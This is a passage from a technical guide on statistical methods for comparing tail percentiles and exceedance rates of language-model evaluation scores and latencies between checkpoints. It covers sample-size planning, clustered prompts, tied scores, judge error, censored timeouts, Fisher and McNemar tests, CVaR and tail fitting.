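| 1,000 | 878 and 922 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.04 |

With 100 scores, the normal p90 of 62.8 has to rise by about 9 points, or 14%, for the change to have an even chance of being detected. With the same sample size and ranks, the required rise is 120% for a tail index of 2 and 380% for a tail index of 1. *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) also finds that, for samples of 50 to 1,000, both the bias and the variance of the sample quantile grow as the tail gets heavier.

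A difference interval for p95 requires at least 86 scores per checkpoint. At that minimum, with index 1, the p95 would have to rise about 14-fold for the interval to exclude zero half the time.

Part of this comes from endpoint subtraction being conservative. But the large-sample formula shows that even an ideal interval, using the true densities and with exactly 95% coverage, would need a factor of about 2.3 for p90 with 100 scores and index 1. Better methods can therefore remove some of the width, but the rest comes from having about ten scores above the percentile.

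The evaluator can also reduce the factor from 4.8 to about 3.6 by testing for a change in only one direction, which uses ranks 84 and 96. A large baseline sample helps more. If months of latency logs determine the baseline's p90 almost exactly, and the candidate runs under the same conditions, the evaluator can assign the whole 5% to the candidate's lower endpoint. With 100 candidate scores, the evaluator then has an even chance of detecting a rise by a factor of about 1.6.

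### Choosing the sample size in advance

Planning should start with the smallest change that matters, such as a 50% rise in latency. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that evaluators have to assume this effect size before they see any results. Otherwise, they tend to treat the difference they observed as the one the study was designed to find.

The percentile comes next, because it has a large effect on the cost. In a Pareto tail, the logarithm of the sample quantile has a standard error of about

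√(q / ((1 − q)n)) / α

so the sample needed for a given relative change is proportional to q/(1 − q). This equals 9 at p90, 19 at p95 and 99 at p99. Moving from p90 to p95 roughly doubles the number of items, and moving to p99 multiplies it by 11. For a fixed shift in normal scores, the multipliers are only about 1.5 and 5.

Then comes n. For a one-sided claim with 2.5% error at each endpoint and an 80% chance of detecting a rise by a factor ρ, the large-sample approximation is

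n ≈ (5.11 / (α ln ρ))² × q / (1 − q)

per checkpoint. The 5.11 is 1.96 for each of the two endpoints, plus 0.84 × √2 for the 80% chance of detection. For a 50% rise with index 2, the formula gives about 360 scores at p90, 750 at p95 and 3,900 at p99. The approximation is slightly optimistic in small samples. With 400 scores at p90 and the actual binomial ranks, the chance of detection is about 82%.

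These numbers are sensitive to the tail index. If it is 1 instead of 2, all three sample sizes are four times as large.

Power calculations for proportions don't have this problem, because the two proportions determine the variance. For example, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that it needed 796 observations per condition to distinguish 50% from 57% with 80% power.

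*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends estimating the required sample from a pilot and then adding a margin. For a percentile, the pilot can replace the Pareto model. With 400 scores per checkpoint, the p90 interval runs from rank 346 to rank 374, and its endpoints typically fall near the 86th and 93rd percentiles of the population. The evaluator can read those two percentiles from earlier baseline data, and the gap between them is roughly the change the planned comparison would detect half the time. This assumes that the candidate's scores are spread similarly in that range. The pilot also has to be large enough to locate the two percentiles, so old logs or results from an earlier checkpoint are more useful than 30 new prompts.

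If the prompt set already exists, a team can run the same calculation in reverse to find the smallest change it can detect. Suppose the team has 100 prompts, its baseline scores have a tail index near 2, and it wants to block a release if p90 rises by 50%. A one-sided comparison has an even chance of detecting a rise of about 90%, so it would miss a 50% rise more than half the time. The team can learn this before evaluating the candidate, while it can still collect more prompts or choose a lower percentile.

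## Shared prompts, repeated samples, tied scores and judge error

The guarantees for a difference interval assume that scores are independent within each sample, and some also assume that the two samples are independent of each other. Evaluation data rarely meet these assumptions. Both checkpoints usually answer the same prompts, often several times each, and a language model grades the responses on a scale with only a few values. Latency logs also include timeouts and busy periods.

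### The same prompts for both checkpoints

If both checkpoints answer the same 100 prompts, a prompt that elicits a harmful response from one tends to elicit one from the other. The samples are then dependent, so the product rule for coverage, which assumes independence, is no longer guaranteed to hold. The Bonferroni rule, which requires 97.5% coverage for each interval, still holds. For p90 with 100 prompts, the interval from rank 83 to rank 97 already meets that requirement.

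Sharing prompts usually makes the estimated difference more precise. Let s be the share of prompts on which both checkpoints score above their own p90. In large samples, the errors of the two sample p90s have correlation

(s − 0.01) / 0.09

If the checkpoints share half of their worst prompts, s is 0.05 and the correlation is 0.44. With equally dense tails, the standard error of the difference is then 25% smaller than with separate prompts. If they share none, the correlation is −0.11 and the standard error is 5% larger. An interval that wrongly assumes independence would then cover the true difference 93.7% of the time instead of 95%. So for smooth distributions and large samples, losing the proof matters more than the drop in coverage.

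Endpoint subtraction can't use the extra precision, because its interval has the same length whatever the correlation. *Comparing two dependent groups via quantiles* (Wilcox and Erceg-Hurn, 2012) recommends a method that can. It estimates each quantile with the Harrell–Davis estimator, a weighted average of all the order statistics with most of the weight near the target rank, and then computes the interval with a percentile bootstrap. For shared prompts, the bootstrap has to resample whole prompts so that each prompt's two scores stay together. In the paper's simulations, the method controlled false positives well even with tied scores, "provided the sample sizes are not too small", and could have substantially more power than the alternatives.

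The condition on sample size matters most in the tail. At p99 with 100 scores, the Harrell–Davis estimator puts about 63% of its weight on the largest score, so it is hardly an average. WRS2's *Paired samples robust t-tests* describes an R function that implements the comparison, but its default quantiles go no higher than 0.9.

### Five prompts and two different questions

With shared prompts, the evaluator can also subtract the scores prompt by prompt. The resulting differences answer another question, as five invented severity scores show:

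| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Candidate | 70 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| Change | +65 | +35 | −5 | −50 | −30 |

With five scores, p80 is the fourth smallest. It is 60 for the baseline and 50 for the candidate, so the difference between the quantiles is −10 and the tail has improved. The changes in ascending order are −50, −30, −5, 35 and 65, so their p80 is +35.

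The −10 compares how bad the candidate's bad responses are with how bad the baseline's are, and it is the relevant number if only the overall amount of severe harm matters. The +35 measures how much worse responses get on the prompts that deteriorate most. It may matter more to a team that has promised existing customers that nothing they rely on will break. Wilcox and Erceg-Hurn cover both comparisons.

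An interval for a quantile of the changes is easier to calculate because there is only one sample. With 100 independent prompts, the 84th and 96th smallest changes cover the true p90 of the changes at least 95.6% of the time, with no subtraction of endpoints and no Bonferroni correction. However, this p90 should not be compared with zero, because it would typically be positive even if the evaluator ran the same checkpoint twice at a nonzero temperature, as some scores would rise by chance and others would fall. Without a real change, the changes are distributed symmetrically around zero, so p10 is as far below zero as p90 is above it, and their sum is zero. The sum is therefore more useful than p90 alone. Adding the corresponding endpoints of 97.5% intervals for p10 and p90 gives an interval for the sum. If that interval lies above zero, the large deteriorations outweigh the large improvements.

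### Several completions for each prompt

Suppose the evaluator samples 20 completions for each of 50 prompts. If they treat the 1,000 scores as independent, they will choose ranks 881 and 919 for a 95% interval for p90. But if the checkpoint returns practically the same completion every time it sees a given prompt, the scores at those ranks are the 45th and 46th smallest of 50 independent scores, and the interval covers the true p90 only 18.5% of the time.

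Real completions vary, so the loss is usually smaller. The standard measure is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of completions per prompt and ρ is the correlation within a prompt. For a percentile, ρ is the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes "this score is at or below Q", not between the scores themselves. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 completions and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 responses carry as much information as 345 independent ones, and the naive 95% interval covers p90 about 75% of the time. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth 95, and coverage is about 45%. More completions can't fix this, because a prompt is never worth more than 1/ρ independent scores.

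Published evaluations often leave out the information needed for this correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example. The card reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so a reader cannot calculate the rate per response.

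The usual advice for means is to average each prompt's completions first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's recommendation to compute standard errors from the question-level means. For a tail percentile, averaging first changes the quantity being estimated and can hide rare, severe responses. Suppose that for every prompt, one completion in 20 has severity 100 and the rest have severity 0. Every prompt then has a mean of 5, so the p99 of the prompt means is 5, while the p99 of the responses is 100.

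Using one completion per prompt still estimates the right percentile and restores the interval's coverage guarantee. With 50 prompts, the interval from the 41st to the 50th smallest score has 97.0% coverage for p90. The evaluator has to choose each completion without looking at the scores, for example by always taking the first.

Keeping only one of each prompt's 20 completions wastes data and makes the result depend on which one the evaluator kept. The evaluator can instead form 20 sets, each with one completion from every prompt, compute an interval from each set, and report the median lower end and the median upper end. The median upper end is too low only if at least half of the 20 upper ends are too low. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most twice the probability that a single upper end is too low. The same reasoning applies to a lower end that is too high. With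 ranks 40 and 50 in each set, the interval between the medians covers the true p90 at least 97.1% of the time, however similar a prompt's completions are. The lower end is one rank lower than it would be with a single set, but both endpoints are steadier.

Sampling more completions per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts unless the method assumes something about the variation within prompts. The minimum sample sizes of 29, 59 and 299 for a one-sided bound on p90, p95 and p99 are therefore counts of prompts. An evaluator with 50 prompts cannot get a distribution-free upper bound on p95, even with a thousand completions per prompt.

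### Widening the ranks to allow for clusters

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, use all the responses and estimate the effect of clustering from the data. They developed the method at Microsoft for page-load times, where each user contributes several page views. Applied to prompts with equal numbers of completions, it works as follows:

1. Find the sample quantile of all the responses together.
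2. For each prompt, compute the share of its completions at or below that value.
3. Divide the standard deviation of these shares by the square root of the number of prompts. This is the standard error of the overall share.
4. Multiply the standard error by 1.96 and move that far in each direction from q, then convert both shares into ranks.

If the shares for the 50 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.028, and the ranks for p90 are about 845 and 956 instead of 881 and 919. The method still needs no density estimate, because the interval's endpoints are scores.

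Adjusting the ranks loses the finite-sample guarantee. Deng and colleagues simulated nominal 95% intervals for p95 with one to ten observations per user. With 100 users, coverage was 94.7% for normal data and 92.0% for log-normal data, compared with 90.4% and 85.5% for a bootstrap. With 1,000 users, all these figures were between 94.0% and 95.5%. A faster version, which computes the ordinary interval and then stretches it, did slightly worse than adjusting the ranks when there were only 100 users.

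Lu and Oh (2026), in *CAQ*, extend the idea to two groups and to analysts who check the results repeatedly as data arrive. They simulated p90 estimates with about ten observations per user and counted an interval as a failure if it missed the true value at any check between 50 and 1,000 users. Howard and Ramdas's intervals, which allow for repeated checks but assume independent observations, never failed when the correlation within users was zero, but failed in 9.8% of runs at a correlation of 0.5 and in 44.8% at 0.9. Lu and Oh's intervals failed in 2.6% to 3.6% of runs throughout. In the comparison of two identical groups, ignoring the clustering by user raised the false-positive rate to 34.2%, compared with 1.2% for their method. The two simulated groups were independent, so the results don't cover checkpoints that share prompts.

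All such corrections need many clusters. *GYROval* gives a conventional minimum of about 50, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard errors from cluster-robust formulas and the cluster bootstrap are both too small when there are few clusters. That paper groups problems by source, and a benchmark may take all its problems from only two to ten sources. Kaur makes the same point about safety prompts written from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups similar prompts automatically and finds that treating every prompt as independent overstates the effective sample size of widely used benchmarks.

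Taking one completion per prompt does not make the scores independent if prompts enter the set in groups, as when someone writes ten variants of each attack. The attack is then the unit to count, and an evaluator who wants the exact guarantee should keep only one variant of each attack. If the evaluator instead draws prompts one at a time, at random, from a large pool of user traffic, the scores are independent even if many of the prompts look alike.

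### Tied scores

A judge that grades severity from 0 to 10 in whole points will produce many ties among 100 responses. Let B be a binomial count with n trials and success probability q. For any distribution, including a discrete one, EnvStats' *Estimate Quantiles of a Distribution Nonparametrically*, the documentation of an R package, gives two inequalities:

P(Q < Y(i)) ≤ P(B ≤ i − 1)

P(Q ≤ Y(i)) ≥ P(B ≤ i − 1)

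Both inequalities are equalities if the distribution is continuous. With ties, the share of the population at or below Q can exceed q, so Y(i) can lie above Q less often than the binomial formula predicts. The share strictly below Q is at most q, so Y(i) reaches Q at least as often as predicted. Applying the first inequality to rank r and the second to rank s shows that the closed interval from Y(r) to Y(s) has at least its stated coverage. The interval must include its endpoints because Q will often equal one of them.

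Tied scores can raise the interval's coverage far above the stated level. Suppose 85% of responses score 6 or lower, 10% score 7 and 5% score higher, so the true p90 is 7. In samples of 100 scores, the interval from rank 83 to rank 97 misses the true p90 about once in 10,000 samples, while the binomial formula gives a maximum miss rate of 1.8%.

The estimated difference between two checkpoints is commonly exactly zero. If at least 97 of 100 responses from each checkpoint score 0, every endpoint is 0 and the difference interval for p90 is [0, 0]. Both p90s are 0 with the guaranteed confidence, so this interval is correct even though it looks like a software error. Scores above p90 could still differ. For example, the candidate's three remaining responses might score 10 and the baseline's 1. Frydman and Simon (2007), in *Discrete Quantile Estimation*, argue that it is legitimate to aim for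 a confidence set with a single value when data are discrete. By their criterion, a 95% set for p90 from 100 scores can contain a single value only if at least 12 of the scores equal it.

Coarse scales also make Δ jump. If 91% of the baseline's responses score 7 or lower and 89% of the candidate's do, that difference of two percentage points moves p90 from 7 to at least 8. Point estimates are especially erratic near such a boundary. If exactly 90% of responses score 7 or lower under both checkpoints, their sample p90s from 100 independent scores each will differ 49% of the time, and larger samples don't reduce this. An evaluator who sees p90 rise by one point on a ten-point scale should therefore look at the share of responses above each score before concluding anything.

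Frydman and Simon propose raising the stated confidence after seeing the ties. In their example with 500 values, the 99% interval for the 0.30 quantile runs from rank 125 to rank 177 and contains the values 19, 20 and 21. Ranks 119 to 185 contain the same three values, so Frydman and Simon report the confidence of the wider interval, 99.87%. They support this approach with simulations. For a release decision, the original confidence level is safer because the higher one depends on ranks chosen from the data.

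### Errors by the judge

If a language model assigned the scores, the intervals described so far are for the p95 of that judge's scores, which may differ from the p95 of true severity. Collecting more responses narrows the interval but doesn't reduce this difference.

Judge errors that average to zero still shift a tail percentile, because they spread the scores out. If true severity is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, its p95 is 66.4. If the judge adds independent errors with the same standard deviation, its scores have the correct mean but a p95 of 73.3. Such errors can also make a change between checkpoints look smaller. If the candidate's true standard deviation is 12 instead of 10, the true p95 rises by 3.3 points, but the p95 of the judge's scores rises by only 2.4.

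Agreement on the average is therefore a poor check, as *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) shows with real judges. It compared 33 judge configurations with human workers who had rated responses to occupational tasks on a nine-point scale. The judge with the smallest average error was only 0.12 points too generous, but it rated 78.4% of responses 7 or higher, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Calibrating the judges to the workers' mean ratings removed nearly all the average error but left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in that share. The ratings measured quality, but the statistical point also applies to ratings of harm.

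A judge that ranked all responses correctly and distorted only the scale would still preserve the sign of Δ. The judges in this study often misordered responses. The median configuration scored 0.631 on a measure of pairwise ordering where guessing scores 0.5.

Asking the same judge to score an item again helps little because the judge mostly repeats its own mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten repeated judgments of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

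### Human labels and evalstats

Judge errors matter most for comparing checkpoints when they differ between the two, as when a judge rewards long answers and the candidate writes shorter ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests on raw judge scores with many kinds of bias and no true difference between conditions. On rating scales, the false-positive rate was highest when the judge's agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", and it returned to the nominal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but it could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81.

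A likely explanation is that a judge's random errors make its bias harder to detect. As those errors shrink, agreement rises and standard errors fall, so a small systematic bias that remains becomes statistically significant.

Arawjo also gives a real case in which six judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average agreed with human raters at 0.66, or "substantial agreement". A test on the judge scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed none (p = 0.47).

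Arawjo's Python toolkit, evalstats, corrects for judge error with prediction-powered inference. Humans label a random subset of the responses. The method estimates the judge's error on that subset, subtracts it from the result for the full set, and includes the correction's uncertainty in the interval. With 30 labels per topic, the corrected test on the essays gave p = 0.31. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, on responses not used to tune the judge's prompt.

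These results concern means and standard tests of whether one group tends to score higher than another. The toolkit does not offer tail percentiles, although the original work on prediction-powered inference includes quantiles. An evaluator could apply the same idea to the share of responses above a cutoff:

corrected share = judge's share in the full set + (human share − judge's share) in the labeled set

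The uncertainty of the correction is a serious problem in the tail. If the judge and the humans disagree on 4% of responses about whether severity exceeds the cutoff, a correction based on 30 human labels has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the 5% share above p95. With 300 labels, the standard error is still about 1.2 points. Labeling more of the responses that the judge scored high would help, if the analysis reweights them. For binary judgments, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that choosing how to allocate human labels across response types can shorten the corrected interval.

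If the evaluator can afford human labels for every response near the top of the ranking, a simpler check is to have humans rescore the responses that determine the endpoints. This catches harmless responses that the judge scored too high but misses severe ones that it scored near zero, so humans also need to rescore a random sample of the remaining responses.

Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. In simulations with yes-or-no, continuous and rating-scale scores, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Only a smoothed bootstrap was accurate or conservative on continuous and rating-scale scores, and no bootstrap reached its nominal coverage on paired yes-or-no data, even at 100 items. This evidence is again about means, mostly of paired data, so it does not directly contradict Wilcox and Erceg-Hurn, who recommend a bootstrap for quantiles. But Deng and colleagues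 did test a tail percentile, and their bootstrap for p95 fell to 85.5% coverage with 100 users. With 100 prompts or fewer, the rank-based interval is safer for p95, although it is longer.

### Timeouts

If a request hits a 30-second time limit, its latency is censored, meaning we know only that it is at least 30 seconds. Dropping such requests would remove the slowest ones from the sample. We can rank them without their exact latencies because we know they belong at the top of the list.

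If every request has the same limit and c of the n requests reach it, all order statistics up to rank n − c are known exactly. For a p90 interval that uses ranks 83 and 97 of 100 requests, up to three timeouts have no effect. With four, Y(97) is a timeout and the upper end is unknown. The lower end is still known with up to 17 timeouts.

For a one-sided claim with ranks 84 and 96, only two of the four interval endpoints have to be measured latencies rather than timeouts. The evaluator can still show that the candidate is slower when it has up to 16 timeouts, provided the baseline has at most four. To show that the candidate is not much slower, the evaluator needs at most four timeouts in the candidate and at most 16 in the baseline.

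Cancellations are harder to handle, because a user may give up after five seconds on a request that would have taken six or sixty. An order statistic is unaffected if it is an observed latency and no request was cancelled before reaching that latency. Otherwise, the evaluator can use the recorded times for the lower end of the interval and move all cancelled requests to the top of the list for the upper end. The true latencies lie between these two cases, so the interval keeps its coverage regardless of why users cancelled. The same method works for a response the judge failed to score, which counts as 0 for the lower end and as the maximum score for the upper end.

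The EnvStats function accepts infinite values but removes them before computing anything. If an analyst codes five timeouts among 100 requests as infinite, the function returns the p90 of the other 95, which is roughly the p86 of all the requests. Coding the timeouts as a very large finite number avoids the problem for whole-rank intervals, but the function interpolates by default, which can mix that arbitrary number into an endpoint.

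When many requests are cancelled, moving them all to the top makes the upper end useless, and the evaluator needs to model the censoring. Kosorok (1999), in *Two-sample quantile tests under general conditions*, developed a test for equal quantiles that works with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard estimate of a distribution from censored data. The R package bpcp compares the shares of requests still running at a fixed time, such as ten seconds. Kaplan–Meier estimates assume that censoring is unrelated to how long the request would have taken. This assumption holds for a fixed time limit but fails when users cancel because a response looks stuck.

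### Load

Requests that arrive together compete for the same machines. When a queue builds up, many requests in a row are slow, so successive latencies resemble each other, as completions of one prompt do. A thousand requests sent within a busy minute may provide little information about the p95 over a week.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019) report in *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* that the standard formula for the variance of a quantile underestimated it by an order of magnitude on LinkedIn's data, where observations are dependent. If the variance estimate is ten times too small, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value less than half the time.

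Evaluators can use existing methods for clustered data if they treat blocks of time as clusters. They divide the log into windows longer than a typical busy spell, then either sample one request from each window or use Deng and colleagues' method to widen the range of ranks. Ten-minute windows give 144 clusters a day. If load differs from one day to the next, each day is a single cluster, so a week of logs contains only seven clusters, however many requests it records.

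Load can also bias the comparison. In *Persona Guardrail*, heavier traffic alone raised the filter's p99. A baseline measured on a quiet Sunday would make almost any candidate measured on Monday look slower, and no confidence interval corrects for that. The evaluator should send requests to both checkpoints in random order, over the same period and on the same hardware. Busy spells then affect both samples, which makes them dependent, as shared prompts do. The two 97.5% intervals have to allow for the clusters within each sample.

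## Other methods when the sample cannot reach the percentile

With 100 independent prompts, no distribution-free method can put a finite upper limit on p99 with 95% confidence, and the upper limit for p95 is the second-largest score. Instead of estimating a percentile, an evaluator can count the responses that exceed a fixed score or average the worst cases. The evaluator can also assume a shape for the tail or make the model produce its rare responses more often.

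### Counting responses above a threshold

Suppose the evaluator decides before the run that a severity above 70 is serious. Each independent response exceeds 70 with the same unknown probability, so the number that do so is binomial. The Clopper–Pearson interval, whose formulas Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) give in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, contains every exceedance rate that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. If none of n responses exceeds the threshold, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is

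1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 3.0% for 100 responses and 9.5% for 30.

Bounding the exceedance rate, the share of responses that score above a threshold such as 70, uses the same calculation as the percentile bounds, because p95 is at or below 70 exactly when at most 5% of responses score above 70. But the exceedance rate has an informative upper limit even when the sample is too small to give one for the percentile. Thirty scores can't put an upper limit on p95 with 95% confidence, yet if all of them are below 70, they show with that confidence that at most 9.5% of responses exceed 70. Very small samples still give only a loose limit. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000 generated tokens per run. Sampling found no harmful response, and the upper end of the two-sided interval was 26.4%, which by the formula corresponds to 12 responses.

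Exceedance rates also suit coarse scales, where percentiles move in jumps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge whose only possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above.

### A comparison with 100 items per checkpoint

Suppose that 4 of the baseline's 100 responses and 12 of the candidate's 100 responses score above 70, and that the checkpoints answered separate random samples of prompts. If both checkpoints exceeded 70 at the same rate, the 16 high-scoring responses would be equally likely to be any 16 of the 200. The probability that at least 12 of them come from the candidate is 3.3%. This is the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, so at the 5% level the evaluator can conclude that the candidate exceeds 70 more often. If only 11 of the candidate's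 responses had scored above 70, the p-value would have been 5.2%, too high for that conclusion.

The one-sided p90 comparison with ranks 84 and 96 is harder to pass because at least 17 candidate responses must exceed a level that at most 4 baseline responses exceed.

The threshold test also works when the sample is too small to give a confidence interval for p99. If 5 candidate responses exceed the threshold and no baseline response does, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 3.0%.

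Fisher's test treats the total of 16 as given, which leaves few possible p-values and makes the test conservative. Unconditional exact tests consider every pair of counts that could have occurred and take the largest false-alarm probability over all values of the common rate. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2017) recommends them when power matters. For a quick approximation, it suggests the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts half the probability of the observed result. The mid-p version gives a p-value of 2.0% here, but it does not guarantee the error rate.

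When counts are small, some exact tests can give a higher p-value for stronger evidence or for a claim that should be easier to show. In one of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, comparing 5 successes out of 9 with 7 out of 7 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0496, but adding an eighth success to the second group raises it to 0.0510. In another, the p-value for showing that a new treatment's failure rate is less than 2.5 percentage points worse is 0.0226, but it rises to 0.0239 for the easier margin of 2.6 points. They recommend ranking the possible results by the difference in proportions, with a rule for breaking ties, because this keeps the p-value from rising when the margin is made easier.

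The evaluator also has to choose how to express the change. In the example, the harmful share tripled from 4% to 12%, while the harmless share fell by a twelfth, from 96% to 88%. The difference is 8 percentage points whichever outcome the evaluator counts, so it is harder to misread than either ratio.

### The same prompts for both checkpoints

Fisher's test assumes independent samples. If both checkpoints answered the same 100 prompts, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where one checkpoint exceeds the threshold and the other does not. Suppose both checkpoints exceeded 70 on 3 prompts, only the baseline did on 1, and only the candidate did on 9. The totals are still 4 and 12, but the test uses only the 10 prompts where the checkpoints differ, which split 9 to 1.

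If the exceedance rates are equal, each of these 10 prompts is as likely to favor one checkpoint as the other. The one-sided p-value is therefore the probability of at most one head in ten tosses of a fair coin, which is 11/1024 or 1.1%. If the checkpoints had failed on entirely different prompts, the split would have been 12 to 4 and the p-value 3.8%. Shared failures thus make this comparison more sensitive, but subtracting the endpoints of two percentile intervals cannot take advantage of them.

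The exact version of McNemar's test is also conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. On average, the exact test needed 49 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points, and the mid-p version needed 43. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the mid-p version, although its rate is not guaranteed to stay below 5% in other settings. In the example, the mid-p version gives a one-sided p-value of 0.6%.

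### What the evaluator gives up by fixing a threshold

With a good threshold, the test can be much more powerful than a comparison of percentile intervals. If the evaluator happens to set the threshold at the baseline's true p90, 100 independent responses per checkpoint give slightly better than an even chance of detecting an increase in the exceedance rate from 10% to 20%. In a Pareto tail with index 1, doubling the scores produces this increase. For the one-sided comparison of p90 intervals to have an even chance of detecting a change, the scores had to be multiplied by about 3.6.

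The evaluator has to choose such a threshold without looking at the scores they will test. Old logs can help with latency, but for a new severity scale there may be nothing to base the choice on, and a threshold that almost no response reaches leaves too few events to compare. Trying several thresholds and reporting the most striking result invalidates the p-value. With five thresholds, a simple correction is to test each at the 1% level. The 4-to-12 result, analyzed as an independent comparison, would then not be significant.

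The count also ignores how far each value is above the limit. If the baseline's four high scores were all 100 and the candidate's twelve were all 71, the test would give the same p-value as if the four were all 71 and the twelve were all 100. For latency, the test can show only that more requests took longer than the limit, not that latency rose by two seconds.

### Averaging the worst cases

A percentile also does not depend on how bad the cases above it are. Suppose that for both checkpoints 90% of responses score 10 and another 5% score 60. The remaining 5% score 65 for the baseline and 100 for the candidate. Both checkpoints have a p95 of 60 and 5% of responses scoring above 60.

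Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the difference. It is the average score among the worst stated share of cases, here the worst 5%, and equals 65 for the baseline and 100 for the candidate. In terms of the quantile function Q,

CVaR(q) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from q to 1

Many papers define CVaR as the average of all scores at or above the quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous scores but can differ when scores are tied. In the example, the second definition also includes the responses that score exactly 60, so the values drop to 62.5 and 80. Two teams comparing CVaRs of tied scores should check that they use the same formula.

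Abhishek and colleagues made CVaR the main statistic of their SHARP benchmark. They ran eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three language models judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined these judgments into a risk score and calculated CVaR as the average score over each model's worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest CVaR, 1.69 (95% interval 1.31 to 2.00), and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest, 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three judges, so its lead may partly reflect a judge favoring its own style of response.

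To compare models, they resampled the prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model to preserve the pairing. The resulting 95% interval for the difference in CVaR excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs of models. If no models had differed, about three of the intervals would have excluded zero by chance.

Two checkpoints of one model will often resemble each other more than these models do, so comparing them may also fail to show which is worse, as happened with the 11 unresolved pairs. The two largest Llama models differed by 0.46, with an interval from −1.36 to 2.44, so 901 prompts were too few to tell which had the worse tail. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between a model's answers to the same prompt.

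CVaR depends on the scale of the scores, unlike a comparison of ranks. SHARP reports CVaR for a combined harm score between 0 and 1 and for a logarithmic version of that score, which orders individual responses in practically the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks slightly worse than Qwen3 235B on the first scale (0.971 against 0.967) but slightly better on the logarithmic scale (3.87 against 3.90). These differences are far too small to matter for choosing between the models, but an evaluator can fully defend a CVaR only if they can justify the distances between severity scores.

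### Why CVaR has no general upper bound

If scores have no maximum, neither the mean nor CVaR has a distribution-free upper bound, because very rare, very large scores can raise both without appearing in the sample. Such scores raise CVaR more than the mean. For example, if one request in a million takes ten million seconds, it adds 10 seconds to the mean but 200 seconds to the CVaR of the worst 5%, because the same total is averaged over one-twentieth as many requests. A larger sample doesn't help, because the slow requests could be even rarer and slower.

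If the scale has a maximum, a bound exists and follows from an exceedance rate. Suppose severity cannot exceed 100 and the evaluator knows with 95% confidence that at most a share u of responses, no more than 5%, scores above a preset threshold t. In the worst case all of that share scores 100 and the rest of the worst 5% scores t, so

CVaR(0.95) ≤ t + (100 − t) × u / 0.05

With t = 20 and no exceedances among 100 responses, u, the upper limit on the exceedance rate, is 3.0% and the bound is 67. One exceedance raises the bound to about 95. With two, u is above 5% and the bound is the trivial 100. If 10 of 1,000 responses exceed the threshold, the bound is about 47.

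A bootstrap interval is usually much shorter because it assumes that the sample represents the tail well. With 100 prompts, the sample CVaR averages only the five worst scores, and no resample can contain a response worse than the worst one observed. The assumption is even less reliable when the tail is heavy. If the scores have a Pareto tail with index below 2, their variance is infinite and the ordinary bootstrap for averages fails even in large samples. If the index is 1 or less, the true CVaR is infinite, but every sample gives a finite estimate.

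### Fitting a shape to the tail

Extreme value theory offers a model for scores beyond the largest one observed. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Among scores above the threshold, the share that exceeds it by more than y is then

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail and equals one divided by the tail index, so index 2 corresponds to ξ = 0.5. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, and a negative ξ implies a maximum score.

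The analyst picks a threshold, estimates ξ and σ from the scores above it, and solves the formula for the percentile. Suppose the aim is to estimate p99.9 from 1,000 scores, which are too few for an order-statistic upper bound, and 50 of them exceed the threshold. On average, 2% of those 50 would exceed p99.9, so p99.9 lies 3.9σ above the threshold if ξ is 0, 12σ if ξ is 0.5 and 49σ if ξ is 1.

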